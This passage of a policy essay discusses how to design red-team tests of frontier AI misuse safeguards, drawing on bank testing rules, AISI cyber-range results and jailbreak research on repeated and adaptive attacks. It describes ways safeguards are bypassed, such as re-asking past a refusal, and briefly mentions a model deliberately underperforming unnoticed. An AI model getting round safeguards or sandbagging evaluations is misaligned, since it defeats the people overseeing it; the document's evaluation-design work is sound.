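Suppose, using invented figures, that a jailbreak through the chat product costs $50,000 to find and a stolen business key that gives the same help costs $2,000. A test of the chat product alone would put the cost of success at $50,000, which is 25 times too high. Adding routes to a test can lower this estimate but never raise it. This applies only to routes that the chosen attacker could use, so a test that imitates a teenage hobbyist can reasonably leave out insiders.

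Recent evidence suggests that most tests for cyber misuse should include less obvious access routes that don't require an account with the developer. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen this rise since September. The NCSC says AI has cut attackers' costs, largely because hacking software is widely available along with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". If the developer bans a reseller, its customers can find another.

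Legitimate resellers raise a different problem, because no single developer controls their platforms. DORA lets banks that share a technology supplier run a joint test, and at least one scenario must then include the supplier's own systems. AI developers whose models are on the same cloud platform could share a test in the same way. They could check whether the platform runs each developer's filters properly and how quickly it passes on warnings about a suspicious customer.

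Downloadable weights remove most of the defences a test would otherwise examine. The Decoder points out that monitoring, classifiers and limits on users depend on controlling access to the model. The model's own refusals remain, but they may be weak even before anyone retrains it. DeepSeek V4-Pro, a downloadable model, sometimes refused to help with reverse engineering, but users could get past the refusal by asking again.

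Nobody can test every attacker on every route. The Bank of England lets testers carry out a step once if several scenarios share it, and then branch out towards different targets. A developer could likewise test once how long a stolen key keeps working and use the answer for both a gang and a state group. DORA's scope document is a good precedent for handling the untested routes, because it must list all of a bank's critical functions and give a reason for each one that the test leaves out.

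### Testing the model or the whole system

Testers who attack a model by itself learn what it can do and what it refuses, but a customer also faces classifiers, account checks, monitoring and staff who can close the account. The model's behaviour can also depend on the account. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a broader range of cyber requests from users it considers high-risk, and expanded the context its monitoring considers for them. Two testers could therefore get different answers to the same request. If the developer has marked the testers' accounts as friendly, they may never encounter the stricter treatment.

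Whether it matters more to test the model alone or the whole system depends on the attacker. A thief who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's classifiers or staff, so testing the model alone is realistic. If a gang rents access instead, only a test of the whole system shows what it would get. Testing both also shows which layer provides the protection, as in SecureBio's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra.

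The staff who investigate misuse are the hardest layer to test, because the test has to be covert, as it is for a bank's blue team. The developer would need a control team of a few people, including someone senior enough to halt an investigation. The testers would open and pay for ordinary accounts, then start on the agreed tasks. The developer would learn how long it took to ban an account and whether its staff linked that account to the testers' other accounts.

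A test can continue after the testers' accounts are banned. When a bank's staff detect the testers, its control team proposes a way to continue without revealing that it is a test. A developer's control team could similarly record the time of the ban and supply new accounts, as long as the report includes the number supplied.

Keeping the test secret from investigators has risks. They might report a convincing simulated attacker to the police or warn other companies, so the control team would need to see such reports before they went out. DORA gives a bank's control team a similar duty to contain any escalation. Investigators would also spend hours on a false case while real ones waited, which is a good reason to keep the test small.

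A successful test could also be dangerous, since the testers would then have whatever the model had given them. For hacking, they can target a replica network, where a working attack harms nobody. Biology has no equally safe equivalent, but the control team could have the testers send alarming requests without seeing the answers. This would test whether the requests are detected, but not how good the model's help is. A covert test therefore looks feasible for cyber misuse and partly feasible for biology.

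### Leg-ups and assumed access

DORA allows a leg-up during the attack only if the testers can't advance by themselves and have no reasonable alternative, for example because they are short of time or resources.

The control team gives the help, but the authority must also approve it. The testers' plan lists the possible leg-ups for each route and the deadlines for providing them, and both the control team and the authority approve the plan before the attack begins. The control team and the authority's test managers must also approve any help the testers later need that is not in the plan. In CBEST, the plan sets out the conditions in which the testers may ask for a leg-up. The testers and the bank discuss one when progress is slow, then agree it with the regulator and record it in the test report.

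The rules need to allow leg-ups because testers have less time than criminals. A gang might send deceptive emails to a bank's staff for eight months before someone gives away a password. Testers with 12 weeks could spend all of that time on emails and learn nothing about the payments system. If the control team gives them a staff login in week four, they have eight weeks left to find out what the gang could do with it.

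Leg-ups can give testers information or access, and both have equivalents in AI. Testers can be told how the filters work, which a patient attacker might learn through months of trial and error. They can be given a model without safeguards, which substitutes for stolen weights or a jailbreak they have not found. They can also be given an account that the developer already trusts, such as one approved for security research, which an attacker would have to steal or earn by behaving like a good customer for months. In AI tests, developers often grant this kind of access at the start, so it is strictly assumed access rather than a leg-up, but it has the same effect on the result.

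The price of a leg-up is that nobody finds out how hard the skipped step was. Take an attack with two steps, where A is getting past the safeguards and B is using the model to break into a network. The chance that the whole attack succeeds is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

Testers who receive a model without safeguards measure only the chance that an attack succeeds once the attacker is past the safeguards. Suppose they succeed half the time. The whole attack would succeed 1% of the time if a real attacker had a 2% chance of getting past the safeguards, and 30% of the time if that chance were 60%. The test result would be the same in both cases.

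Giving testers a login can also distort the results for the part of the attack they do test. They haven't set off any alarms getting in, which makes their task easier than the attacker's. On the other hand, an attacker who got that far would probably be more skilled than the average tester. These errors work in opposite directions, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

A developer can recover some of the information lost by skipping a step if testers attempt that step first. If they spend three weeks trying to get past the classifiers before receiving a version without them, the developer learns that three weeks was not enough for this team. A second team could also keep working on the skipped step while the first moves ahead. The missing information matters much less when testers fail even after skipping a step, because the attack would have stopped at the later step anyway.

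Readers also need to know that the testers were given help. DORA requires both the testers' report and the bank's summary to list any leg-ups. The attestation, which certifies that the test took place, doesn't have to mention them, so someone who sees only the attestation may not know how much help the testers had.

### The Zero Energy test

A recent result on Zero Energy shows how much depends on starting access. Zero Energy is AISI's hardest cyber range so far, a simulated network for practising attacks. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), it is meant to test whether models can find and exploit a way through a company network by themselves when nobody has planted one.

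*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a test on the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built the network with the US security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review the security design. The models started on a machine connected to the network but had no login for the company's systems. The target was the company's research systems, and the flag was a particular administrator's credential that would give the models control of them. AISI gave the models this objective and no further guidance.

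Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra captured the flag in all 12 runs. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, while the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The earlier GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, with a median run of 42.6 hours and $429. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

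This was a large advance on AISI's earlier range, The Last Ones, a weakly defended network with a planted chain of 32 steps. In AISI's tests, Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish that range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that the institute had expected Zero Energy to remain unsolved for much longer.

The models had considerable help, some of it intentional. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the cyber safeguards were off, so the results do not reflect what happens when they are on, as in public use. The models also started with a connection to the network, which an outsider would have to obtain. AISI's earlier ranges likewise began after the attacker had got in.

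A misconfigured router also gave the models unplanned access to protected internal systems. They didn't have to break into the outward-facing machines first, so the result doesn't show how hard that step would have been. The error probably wasn't decisive by itself, since GPT-5.6 Sol failed on the same range, but AISI would have to fix the router and rerun the test to know how much it mattered.

The network also lacked some defences. Security software ran automatically, but no person or AI system investigated alerts or responded to the attack. One of Windows' built-in protections was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest updates. The network was small and had no real users or cloud services, whereas most companies now depend on the cloud.

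These conditions describe a fairly specific attacker, who has GPT-6.2 Astra or an equally capable model without its safeguards, and already has a connection inside a small company's well-designed but unmonitored network. The attacker needs no hacking skill during the attack, because the model works alone. Their budget and time would fit the lowest of RAND's five levels, OC1, which allows several days and up to $1,000, enough for nearly six runs at the median cost of $168. But RAND's OC1 attacker starts with nothing, while this one starts with the model and the connection, both of which may be hard to get. The $168 doesn't include the cost of getting them.

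A user with a good enough jailbreak, an insider, or a criminal who has stolen an approved researcher's login could get hold of a model like this. In time, anybody might be able to download one. The Decoder reports that the best downloadable models have matched the cyber performance that leading models had reached four months earlier. AISI cautions that this doesn't predict whether they will match the most recent jumps in ability. If they do, any attacker with enough computing power will be able to use such a model with safeguards off.

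The result doesn't represent an ordinary OpenAI customer, who would have to get past the safeguards, or a gang attacking a bank with a competent security team. In a median run, that team would have had more than 15 hours to notice the intruder. Some security teams would still miss the intruder, and AISI's test can't show how many. The goal was also narrow, because the models only had to take control of the research systems. That is a serious breach, but they didn't have to steal a large amount of data unnoticed or extort money from the company.

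Repeating a test on one network improves the estimate of a model's success rate on that network but provides little information about its success rate on others. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs on Zero Energy, which gives 95% confidence that its true success rate on that network is at least 78%.

The earlier model's results were less striking in a test with a different scope. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model looked for unknown flaws in real software and hardware. It solved 39% of the challenges rated Hard and none of those rated Elite. The findings are compatible because breaking into a particular network and finding new flaws in widely used products are different tasks, and a threat actor may need to do only one of them.

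The distinction also matters for AISI's statement that its results support OpenAI's "Critical" cyber rating for both Astra models. Under OpenAI's definition, a model reaches that threshold if it can either find and exploit serious unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. Zero Energy is evidence mainly for the second ability, though no defenders were present.

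The result is best read as a minimum for a state group. AISI notes that better software around the model, a larger budget or guidance from a human expert could all improve the model's performance, and a state could supply all three. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a skilled human hacker. To represent the extortion gang from the scenarios above, AISI would have to repair the router, add defenders and make the testers obtain their own access to the model. If the testers failed to get access within an agreed time, AISI could still supply it as a leg-up and would then report how long they had tried.

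## Staffing the red team

A developer that wants to imitate an extortion gang of ten professionals needs people with the skills to do it. The financial rules are a useful starting point because they set numerical requirements for who may red team a bank.

### What banks must look for

For a DORA test, the European Commission requires an external red team to have a manager with at least five years' experience of penetration testing and red teaming, and at least two other testers with two years each. Between them they must have worked on at least five earlier assignments, and their skills must include writing exploits, deceiving staff and breaking into buildings. The bank shows the authority evidence that the team meets these requirements before signing a contract, and the authority can block the hire.

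The intelligence provider must come from outside the bank, even when the bank's own staff carry out the attack. Its team needs a manager with five years' experience in threat intelligence and a colleague with two. If one company supplies both services, the intelligence staff must work separately from the testers and not report to them.

The UK relies more on examinations. The Bank of England's *CBEST Implementation Guide* requires testing firms to employ people with certificates from CREST, a not-for-profit body that sets standards for cybersecurity companies. CREST has separate certificates for intelligence managers, attack managers and specialist attackers. In the specialist exam, CREST gives candidates a dossier on a threat actor and its goals. They spend three hours on written papers and three attacking a simulated network, and part of their mark depends on whether the network's monitoring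 detects them.

Grading testers on stealth would suit AI testing too, since someone who misuses a model has to avoid a ban. But a six-hour exam can't show whether a tester would still have new ideas in the third month of an attack. Certified staff must sign off all major work, but they may not do all of it themselves. The Bank of England therefore tells banks to report a provider that seems to be using underqualified people. Providers must also report a bank that hides its weak systems, warns its defenders or presses for a favourable report.

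### Internal testers and rotation

Under the EU's DORA regulation, some banks may use their own staff as testers if the authority approves, but the largest banks, those classed as significant, may not. The European Commission requires an internal team to have at least three people, all of whom have worked for the bank or its group for the previous 12 months. Firms that may use internal testers must still bring in external ones for every third test, and a team that mixes the two counts as internal. DORA requires a test only once every three years unless the authority asks for more, so a firm could go nine years between external teams.

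That interval would be far too long for an AI developer that releases several models a year. A better rule would require an external test for every major release, with internal testing in between. Internal testers are still valuable because they know how the filters work, so they can imitate an insider or an outsider who has studied the system for months. But they work for a company that wants to launch the product, and their managers may set the launch date.

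Even external testers can become too familiar with the firm they test. The Bank of England encourages firms to change providers between CBEST tests, and said in January 2026 that regulators would look more closely at firms that had not. One aim of changing is to avoid depending too heavily on a single company.

Rotating AI red teams also means losing experience. Trajectory Labs took five days to adapt an approach from an earlier version of Fable 5's safeguards, whereas a new contractor would have started with nothing. Patient attackers also build on what they learned last time. A developer could keep one team from test to test and replace a second team each time. If the new team quickly finds something the regular team missed, it's probably time to replace the regular team too.

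### Who should test a frontier model

Copying DORA's experience requirements would exclude almost everyone, because ChatGPT appeared only in November 2022 and few people had tried to jailbreak a chatbot before then. Experience also goes out of date quickly when safeguards change every few months. A team's record of results is more useful, so a developer should ask which protected models the team has broken, how long each took and which ones it failed to break.

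The failures help show how much a clean result from that team should reassure a developer. Suppose the developer thinks there is an even chance that its safeguards have a weakness the real attacker could find. If the team usually finds 90% of such weaknesses and finds nothing this time, the chance that one exists falls to about 9%. If the team usually finds only 20%, the chance falls to 44%. Nobody knows these detection rates precisely, but a developer could estimate them by planting weaknesses in a private copy of the system and counting how many the team finds.

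A full team needs several kinds of people, and one person may fill more than one role.

| Role | Cyber test | Biological test |
|---|---|---|
| Finder, who gets past the safeguards | Specialists in attacking language models | The same specialists |
| User, who tries to apply the help | Someone with the simulated gang's hacking skills | Science graduates without specialist training in weapons |
| Judge, who decides whether the help would work | People who have broken into well-defended networks | Biologists with laboratory experience of the relevant methods |
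| Intelligence analyst, who describes the attacker | An outside expert on criminal and state hackers | An outside expert on terrorism and weapons programmes |
| Cleared adviser, who checks against secret information | Someone who knows how state hackers operate | Someone who knows why past weapons programmes failed |

An adviser with security clearance matters most when the attacker is a state or the threat is a weapon, because governments keep much of their knowledge of these subjects secret. A biologist without clearance might not realise that a model's answer solves a problem that held up a real weapons programme. A cleared adviser could recognise this but might not be allowed to explain why it matters, so the developer may receive a verdict without the reasons. A cleared adviser may also be very bad at jailbreaking, since clearance only gives permission to see secrets.

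Tarre (2026), in *CREST launches AI testing standard for cyber firms*, reports that in August CREST began accrediting companies that test generative AI systems. Assessors look at staff competence, methods, tools and the evidence behind a firm's conclusions, and they expect tests to cover the whole system around a model. Applicants must also hold or apply for CREST's ordinary penetration testing accreditation. Accreditation should help developers reject firms that advertise AI testing but lack the skills to do it. But the areas Tarre lists don't include biology or chemistry, so an accredited firm may still have nobody who can judge an answer about a pathogen.

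### Getting an answer and using it

A person who is good at getting forbidden answers from a model may be bad at judging them. Suppose a team gets answers to 40 of 100 forbidden questions about a pathogen. Biologists find that ten of the answers are correct, and the graduates who play the user could act on only two. The success rate is 40% if the team judges the answers, 10% if the biologists do, and 2% if the graduates do.

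Jailbreakers may count confident nonsense as a success, or dismiss a brief remark that an expert would recognise as the missing step. In a cyber test, they can settle many of these questions by trying the answers on a replica network, but in biology the developer must rely on expert opinion. At least two experts should grade each answer separately. They should also grade some answers from a version of the model without safeguards, without knowing which version produced each answer, so that their view of the safeguards can't influence the grades.

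A skilled judge can also make the simulated attacker look more capable than the real one. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) had AI models attack other models and varied which model judged the attempts. A better judge made almost no difference to whether at least one of 25 attempts worked, but it made the top-ranked attempt more likely to be one that worked.

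Their graders looked for harmful compliance, not scientific accuracy, but a human novice could have the same problem. A novice with 25 answers, only one of them correct, may well choose a wrong one. If a professor of virology picks out the best answer, the test represents an attacker who has a professor to consult. The developer should therefore also record which answer the person playing the user would have chosen.

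### When the model is more capable than its attacker

Panfilov and colleagues mainly studied what happens when a target becomes more capable than its attacker. They removed the refusals from 22 models and used them to attack 29 targets, giving more than 600 attacker-target pairs. The attackers used four automated methods that imitate human red teamers, with up to 25 attempts at each of 50 harmful requests. The researchers measured ability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark covering many academic subjects.

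More capable models were better attackers, and their average success rose almost in a straight line with their benchmark scores. More capable targets were harder to break, and success fell quickly once the target's score passed the attacker's. For a typical target, the fitted relationship is

logit(success) = 1.73 × [logit(a) − logit(t)] − 0.79

*a* and *t* are the attacker's and target's scores, written as fractions, and logit(p) is the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p). The term in square brackets is the ability gap, which is zero when the two scores are equal. At that point the attacker succeeds on about 31% of requests.

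Panfilov and colleagues then used this relationship to forecast the success of a human red teamer, assuming a human score of 89.8%. The formula gives these results:

| Target's score | Predicted success of the human attacker |
|---|---|
| 80% | 64% |
| 89.8% | 31% |
| 95% | 11% |
| 98% | 2% |

No humans took part, so these are predictions about a person who behaves like the study's AI attackers. Human red teamers apply what they learn from one request to the next and can keep working for weeks, as Panfilov and colleagues partly acknowledge. Four early Llama models were also much harder to break than expected from their scores, possibly because their developer had trained them to refuse more often or to resist attacks.

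AISI's experience supports the direction of the forecast but not its steepness. Its experts have taken longer to break newer biological safeguards, but within hours they still got answers to some hacking questions from Fable 5, which is far more capable than any model in the 2025 experiment. The formula covers 25 attempts, and AISI's specialists make more than that.

Human testers can still represent real attackers when their success rate falls. If nobody can talk a model into helping, real attackers will fail too, and a test that finds no jailbreaks will be correct. Testers stop being representative when attackers have AI helpers that the testers lack. A gang could download a strong model, remove its refusals and have it search for jailbreaks. Testers who play that gang need a model at least as good, and the developer should repeat the test when a much stronger downloadable model appears.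 Panfilov and colleagues recommend the same kind of re-evaluation for systems already in use.

A model can also exceed the expertise of the people judging its output. If it proposes a laboratory method that no expert has seen, the judges may not be able to tell whether it would work. A cyber team can usually find out by running the model's code, but a biology team may have to report that it doesn't know. The developer would then be safer treating the method as possibly useful to an attacker than counting it as a failed attack.

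In the same experiment, the attackers' success correlated most strongly with their scores in social sciences, including psychology, and less strongly with those in science and mathematics. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that good attackers may depend on persuasion and an understanding of how others think. This is speculative because multiple-choice questions don't measure persuasion and people may differ from models. Still, the result gives some support for hiring finders for their talent at manipulation and relying on the judges for scientific knowledge.

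### AI systems as red team members

Simpson (2026), writing for CREST, reports that 69% of penetration testing providers use AI and that 76% have increased their use over the past year. In July 2026, CREST introduced an accreditation for AI-enabled penetration testing, which Compare the Cloud's *Ten firms earn first CREST accreditation for AI-enabled penetration testing* describes as a standard for using AI while maintaining human oversight.

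The most obvious advantage of automated attackers is volume. With 600 pairs, 50 requests per pair and 25 attempts per request, a single attack method in the 2025 experiment could involve 750,000 attempts. At the 36 seconds per attempt that Anthropic estimated for its public bounty, people would need 7,500 hours to make that many. Automated attackers can also repeat a test exactly after a developer changes a filter, which people find tedious and do inconsistently.

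Automated attackers miss some things that people find. Panfilov and colleagues note that humans have discovered several general approaches that automated systems did not produce on their own, and that these often worked on many models. But programs with access to a model's internal workings have found strange, effective inputs that human testers often miss. Automated attackers trained against one model often do badly against newer ones, so a developer can't rely on the same one for years.

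Few studies directly compare automated attackers with human red teamers. Panfilov and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Kritz and colleagues as evidence that the best AI attackers perform about as well as experienced human red teamers. In the tests of Fable 5, however, AISI's experts seem to have got further than the automated attackers. The tasks and conditions differed, so this is only weak evidence that skilled people still have an advantage. In the Fable 5.1 tests, neither kind of attacker got a complete exploit from that model alone, so those results don't show which is more capable.

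A fair comparison of human and AI red teams would give both the same target, tasks, access and budget. It should also include a third team of people who direct AI attackers, since a capable group of attackers would probably work that way. Until someone runs such a comparison, a developer has good reason to use both people and AI. The AI can try thousands of variations while people look for new approaches and check whether the AI's reported successes are real.

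AI models with ordinary safety training often refuse to act as attackers in red teaming, so a developer who wants to use them this way needs a version without refusals and must guard it carefully. A model might also deliberately perform below its ability without its human supervisors noticing. Attacker and target models from the same developer may share blind spots, so it would be sensible to include an attacker built by someone else.

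### Independence

The EU's Code of Practice defines an "independent external" evaluator as a person or organisation with no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. The evaluator must also reach its conclusions free from the developer's control, which contract terms and conflict-of-interest policies help ensure.

Under the Code's definition, a company that earns most of its income from one developer is hard to call independent, even if its staff are scrupulous. One that earns 2% of its income from the developer probably qualifies. The definition sets no threshold, so a testing firm should publish the share of its revenue that comes from the developer and the number of earlier contracts. A firm that hopes for a renewal has a reason to soften its report, though repeat contracts don't prove bias, since a developer may rehire a firm because it is good.

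How the developer pays also affects what the testers look for. Testers on a fixed fee earn the same however hard they try, while a bonus for each success encourages effort but also tempts them to exaggerate their findings. A base fee with a bonus would combine the advantages, provided that judges with no share in the bonus decide what counts as a success. The testers should not also be responsible for building the safeguards. The European Commission applies a similar principle to banks, barring intelligence staff from defending the bank they are assessing.

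Testers need to keep a working jailbreak confidential until the developer has fixed it. But if the contract also lets the developer decide whether the findings are ever published, readers may see only the results that favor the developer. SecureBio published its own report on GPT-6.2 Astra, so readers can check OpenAI's account against it. For evaluators who examine a model after release, the EU Code lets a developer block publication for at most 30 business days, unless publishing would materially increase the risk.

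A developer that signs the Code also promises not to retaliate against those evaluators, legally or technically, for testing the model or publishing what they find. The evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse private data, create a serious danger to the public or use their findings as a threat, and they must follow the developer's disclosure procedure. They should also receive free access to the model's most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards.

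However, the developer sets the criteria for choosing these evaluators. A researcher it has not accepted may not be able to rely on the promise, and could lose their account or face legal action for the same work. This discourages the people a developer would not have thought to hire. An open promise not to sue anyone who tests in good faith would reach more of them, but would make it harder for the developer to tell researchers from attackers.

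### When there are not enough qualified people

Developers could object that such a team is impossible to hire. Few people can break the best safeguards, fewer also know virology, and some of them already work for the developers. The objection has some merit, and strict entry requirements could leave a handful of firms with all the work, which would make it harder to rotate red teams and keep them independent.

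Financial regulators foresaw the same problem. In exceptional circumstances, the European Commission lets a bank hire testers or an intelligence provider who don't meet all the requirements for experience, references, insurance and separation. The bank must show that qualified providers are unavailable, reduce the extra risks and record how it reduced them. The authority still assesses the choice. The exception doesn't cover the rules on safe conduct, so the team must still remove its malware afterwards and not deliberately interrupt a critical service.

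An AI developer could follow the same procedure. It would first record whom it approached and which skills it could not find. It could then compensate by pairing jailbreakers with biologists who have never attacked a model, borrowing government specialists, or sharing a scarce team with other developers. It could also give a weaker team more leg-ups to make up for some of the skill the team lacks.

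None of these measures fully replaces the missing expert. If a developer can find good jailbreakers but no qualified biologist, it can still learn whether the jailbreakers get past the safeguards. It should report how many answers they obtained and state that nobody qualified has checked whether the answers would work.

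## Setting the time, money and elicitation effort

A well-qualified red team can still miss a weakness if it stops too soon. To decide how much effort is enough, a developer needs to know how many attempts the simulated attacker could make and how much time and money they could spend.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose every attempt to get past a model's safeguards has the same chance of success, p, and no attempt affects any other. All n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so

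P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 0.1%, one attempt in a thousand succeeds on average. A test of 200 attempts then has an 82% chance of finding nothing, so the safeguards would probably pass. If the developer bans each account after 50 attempts, an attacker with one account has a 5% chance of succeeding, but an attacker with 100 accounts can make 5,000 attempts and has a 99% chance.

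The same formula gives an upper limit on p when all n attempts fail. The limit is the value of p that would produce n failures only 5% of the time, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, which gives p ≈ 3/n when n is large. If 200 attempts all fail, p is therefore below about 1.5% with 95% confidence. That is weak reassurance, because at 1.5% even the attacker with a single account would succeed 53% of the time.

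Combining the two formulas shows how large a test would have to be. If the attacker can make m attempts, and the developer wants 95% confidence that the attacker's overall chance of success is below a limit L, the test needs about

n = 3m / −ln(1 − L)

clean attempts.

| Limit on the attacker's chance | Clean attempts needed against one account (m = 50) | Clean attempts needed against 100 accounts (m = 5,000) |
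|---|---|---|
| 50% | 220 | 22,000 |
| 10% | 1,400 | 140,000 |
| 5% | 2,900 | 290,000 |

Under these assumptions, a test must be several times larger than the attack it represents, and nearly 60 times larger for the strictest limit. At the 36 seconds per attempt that Anthropic estimated for its public bounty, people would need 2,900 hours to make 290,000 attempts. The table also shows that a developer whose bans reliably hold an attacker to 50 attempts needs a test only a hundredth of the size, but it first has to measure how quickly it bans people.

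### When attempts are not independent

Real attackers learn, so someone whose first 200 attempts fail may find a promising approach on the next one and succeed often after that. Early failures are then a poor guide to later attempts, and the 3/n bound makes the safeguards look stronger than they are against a patient attacker.

Attempts can also be too similar. Suppose a team makes 200 attempts by trying 20 small variations on each of ten ideas, and a filter that blocks one variation of an idea also blocks the other 19. The team has then tested only ten ideas, and ten failures are compatible with a success chance of up to 26% for each new idea.

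Accounts may not be independent either. A developer that notices a shared payment method could close 90 accounts at once, long before the attacker has made 5,000 attempts. But an attacker may also learn from the first few bans how to keep later accounts open longer.

The chance of success also varies from one harmful request to another. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of this variation. The researchers used three automated attacks on GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B, with 159 harmful requests and up to 1,000 attempts at each. They then checked how well the results of 100 attempts predicted the results of 1,000.

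For one attack on GPT-4.1-mini, the simple formula, applied to each request's observed success rate, predicted that 77% of the requests would succeed at least once in 1,000 attempts, but 93% did. One reason is that the formula assigns zero chance of success to a request that failed in all 100 attempts. A request with a 0.3% chance of success per attempt would fail 100 times in a row 74% of the time, yet it would succeed at least once in 1,000 attempts 95% of the time.

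A better forecast allows for this hidden variation. Feng and colleagues assume that the chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve for values between 0 and 1. If S(n) is the share of requests that succeed at least once in n attempts, the share for a larger number N is roughly

S(N) = 1 − [1 − S(n)] × (n/N)^α

The value of α comes from the pattern of successes in the small test, and a higher α means that the remaining requests succeed after fewer additional attempts. If 60% of requests succeed within 100 attempts and α is 0.4, about 84% will succeed within 1,000. Across 12 combinations of attack, model and judge, this method was off by 1.7 percentage points on average, compared with 12 points for the simple formula.

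The success rates don't apply to current frontier models, because both targets were old or small and nobody banned the attackers. The method also can't be used after a test in which every attack failed, because it estimates α from the pattern of successes.

A developer can also use its model's internal probabilities to calculate how likely the model was to give a particular harmful answer, even when it refused. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) did this for small sets of requests and extrapolated from the ten riskiest in each set. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual risk. That is impressive for such a long extrapolation, but a factor of ten can separate a 5% risk from a 50% one. The forecasts also assume that the attacker doesn't adapt.

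### One success or many

Attackers differ in how reliably they need a jailbreak to work. *The Great Pretender* (2026) therefore distinguishes between succeeding at least once in a series of attempts and succeeding every time. A jailbreak that works half the time has a 99.9% chance of working at least once in ten attempts, but only a 0.1% chance of working all ten times. A person with a single question about a pathogen needs only one success. A criminal who wants a model to carry out a long attack needs something closer to success every time, unless they can retry each failed step without losing their account.

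The number of attempts can change which attack looks best. In the experiment by Feng and colleagues, one method was less successful than another on the first attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) also reports that two attacks swapped rank when the number and arrangement of attempts changed. A developer that chooses its testers' tools by first-attempt success may therefore pick the wrong ones for imitating a patient attacker.

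More attempts also produce more false successes if the judging is careless. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, repeated attempts appeared to succeed on every request when the check looked only for refusal phrases. The apparent success rate fell to 50% when an AI judge evaluated the answers, and to 42% in an informal human review. A tester who makes thousands of attempts should save some budget for checking the apparent successes.

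### Fixed and adaptive attacks

How testers use their time can matter more than how much they have. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and against hidden instructions that hijack an AI agent. The designers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but they had usually tested with fixed lists of known attacks, or with automated attacks that had small computing budgets and were not adapted to the defence.

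Nasr and colleagues tailored their attacks to each of 12 defences and gave them large computing budgets. Success rates rose above 90% for most of the defences. For one, the rate rose from 2% with fixed attacks to 96% with tailored ones. One filter was more resistant, but the attacks still got past it 71% of the time.

Knowing how a defence worked also helped attackers. Against one defence, an automated attack with no knowledge of the design succeeded 76% of the time, and one with full knowledge succeeded 95%. This supports giving testers the design documents.

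On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while human participants collectively succeeded every time. The comparison favours the people because more than 500 took part in the contest and only one had to succeed in each scenario, so it doesn't show that one average tester would beat the automated search.

Nasr and colleagues did not limit their attackers' computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could fail, not how much it would cost to break. That is a sensible way to test a researcher's claim that a defence is robust. A developer deciding whether to release a model also needs to know the cost, because a safeguard that only a state could afford to break would still stop an extortion gang. The 12 defences were also mostly single components, without the account bans and investigators that a real attacker would face.

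Still, the gap between 2% and 96% is a strong reason to give testers time to study the current safeguards, because a team that spends 74 hours replaying old attacks represents a weaker attacker than one that spends the same time designing new ones.

### Comparing person-hours

Hours are the simplest way to compare a test with an attack, as long as the assumptions are clear. The table assumes a 40-hour week and counts three months as 13 weeks. For DORA, it assumes that the European Commission's minimum team of three works full time for the minimum 12 weeks.

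| Effort | Calculation | Person-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Labs on Fable 5.1 | As Anthropic reported | 74 |
| Three contractors for a week | 3 × 1 × 40 | 120 |
| Smallest DORA attack on a bank | 3 × 12 × 40 | 1,440 |
| The EU Code's ten professionals for three months | 10 × 13 × 40 | 5,200 |
| The same ten for six months | 10 × 26 × 40 | 10,400 |

The Code's attackers have at least 3.6 times as many hours as a minimal DORA team and 70 times as many as Trajectory Labs. Their budget of up to €1 million would pay for 5,200 hours at about €192 each if they spent it all on labour. A developer could therefore nearly match these attackers with the same budget, although the most sought-after testers may charge more.

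The threat model should state what share of its time a gang would spend on the AI model, since most of that time could go to other work, such as choosing victims and laundering money. If the share is a fifth, the figure falls to 1,040 hours, which is still 14 times what Trajectory Labs had.

Developers may also say they can't delay a release for three months. They could shorten the test by hiring more people. About 33 testers could put in 5,200 hours in four weeks, but they would have less time to learn from each other's failures. Developers could also start on an earlier model with similar safeguards, as Anthropic did, and keep the last few weeks for the version they plan to release. The early hours count only to the extent that the two models' safeguards are similar.

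### Computing budgets

Person-hours become less informative when AI does much of the work. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, describes an attack on HAWK, a proposed US standard for digital signatures that could resist quantum computers. HAWK had survived two years of expert review when Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day.

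The work took 60 hours, less than Trajectory Labs spent on Fable 5.1, but it cost about $100,000 in model usage. Evaluators with a few hundred dollars might well have concluded that the model couldn't break HAWK. A gang with €1 million could pay for several projects of this size. But a developer can't tell from one success how often such projects succeed, or assume that another $100,000 would lead to another discovery.

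More systematic evidence comes from tests that vary the number of tokens, the words or parts of words that a model reads and writes. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published with Irregular, describes tests that allowed AI agents 50 million tokens per attempt, much more than usual. The agents failed to solve about 8% of AISI's tasks with 10 million tokens but solved them with 50 million.

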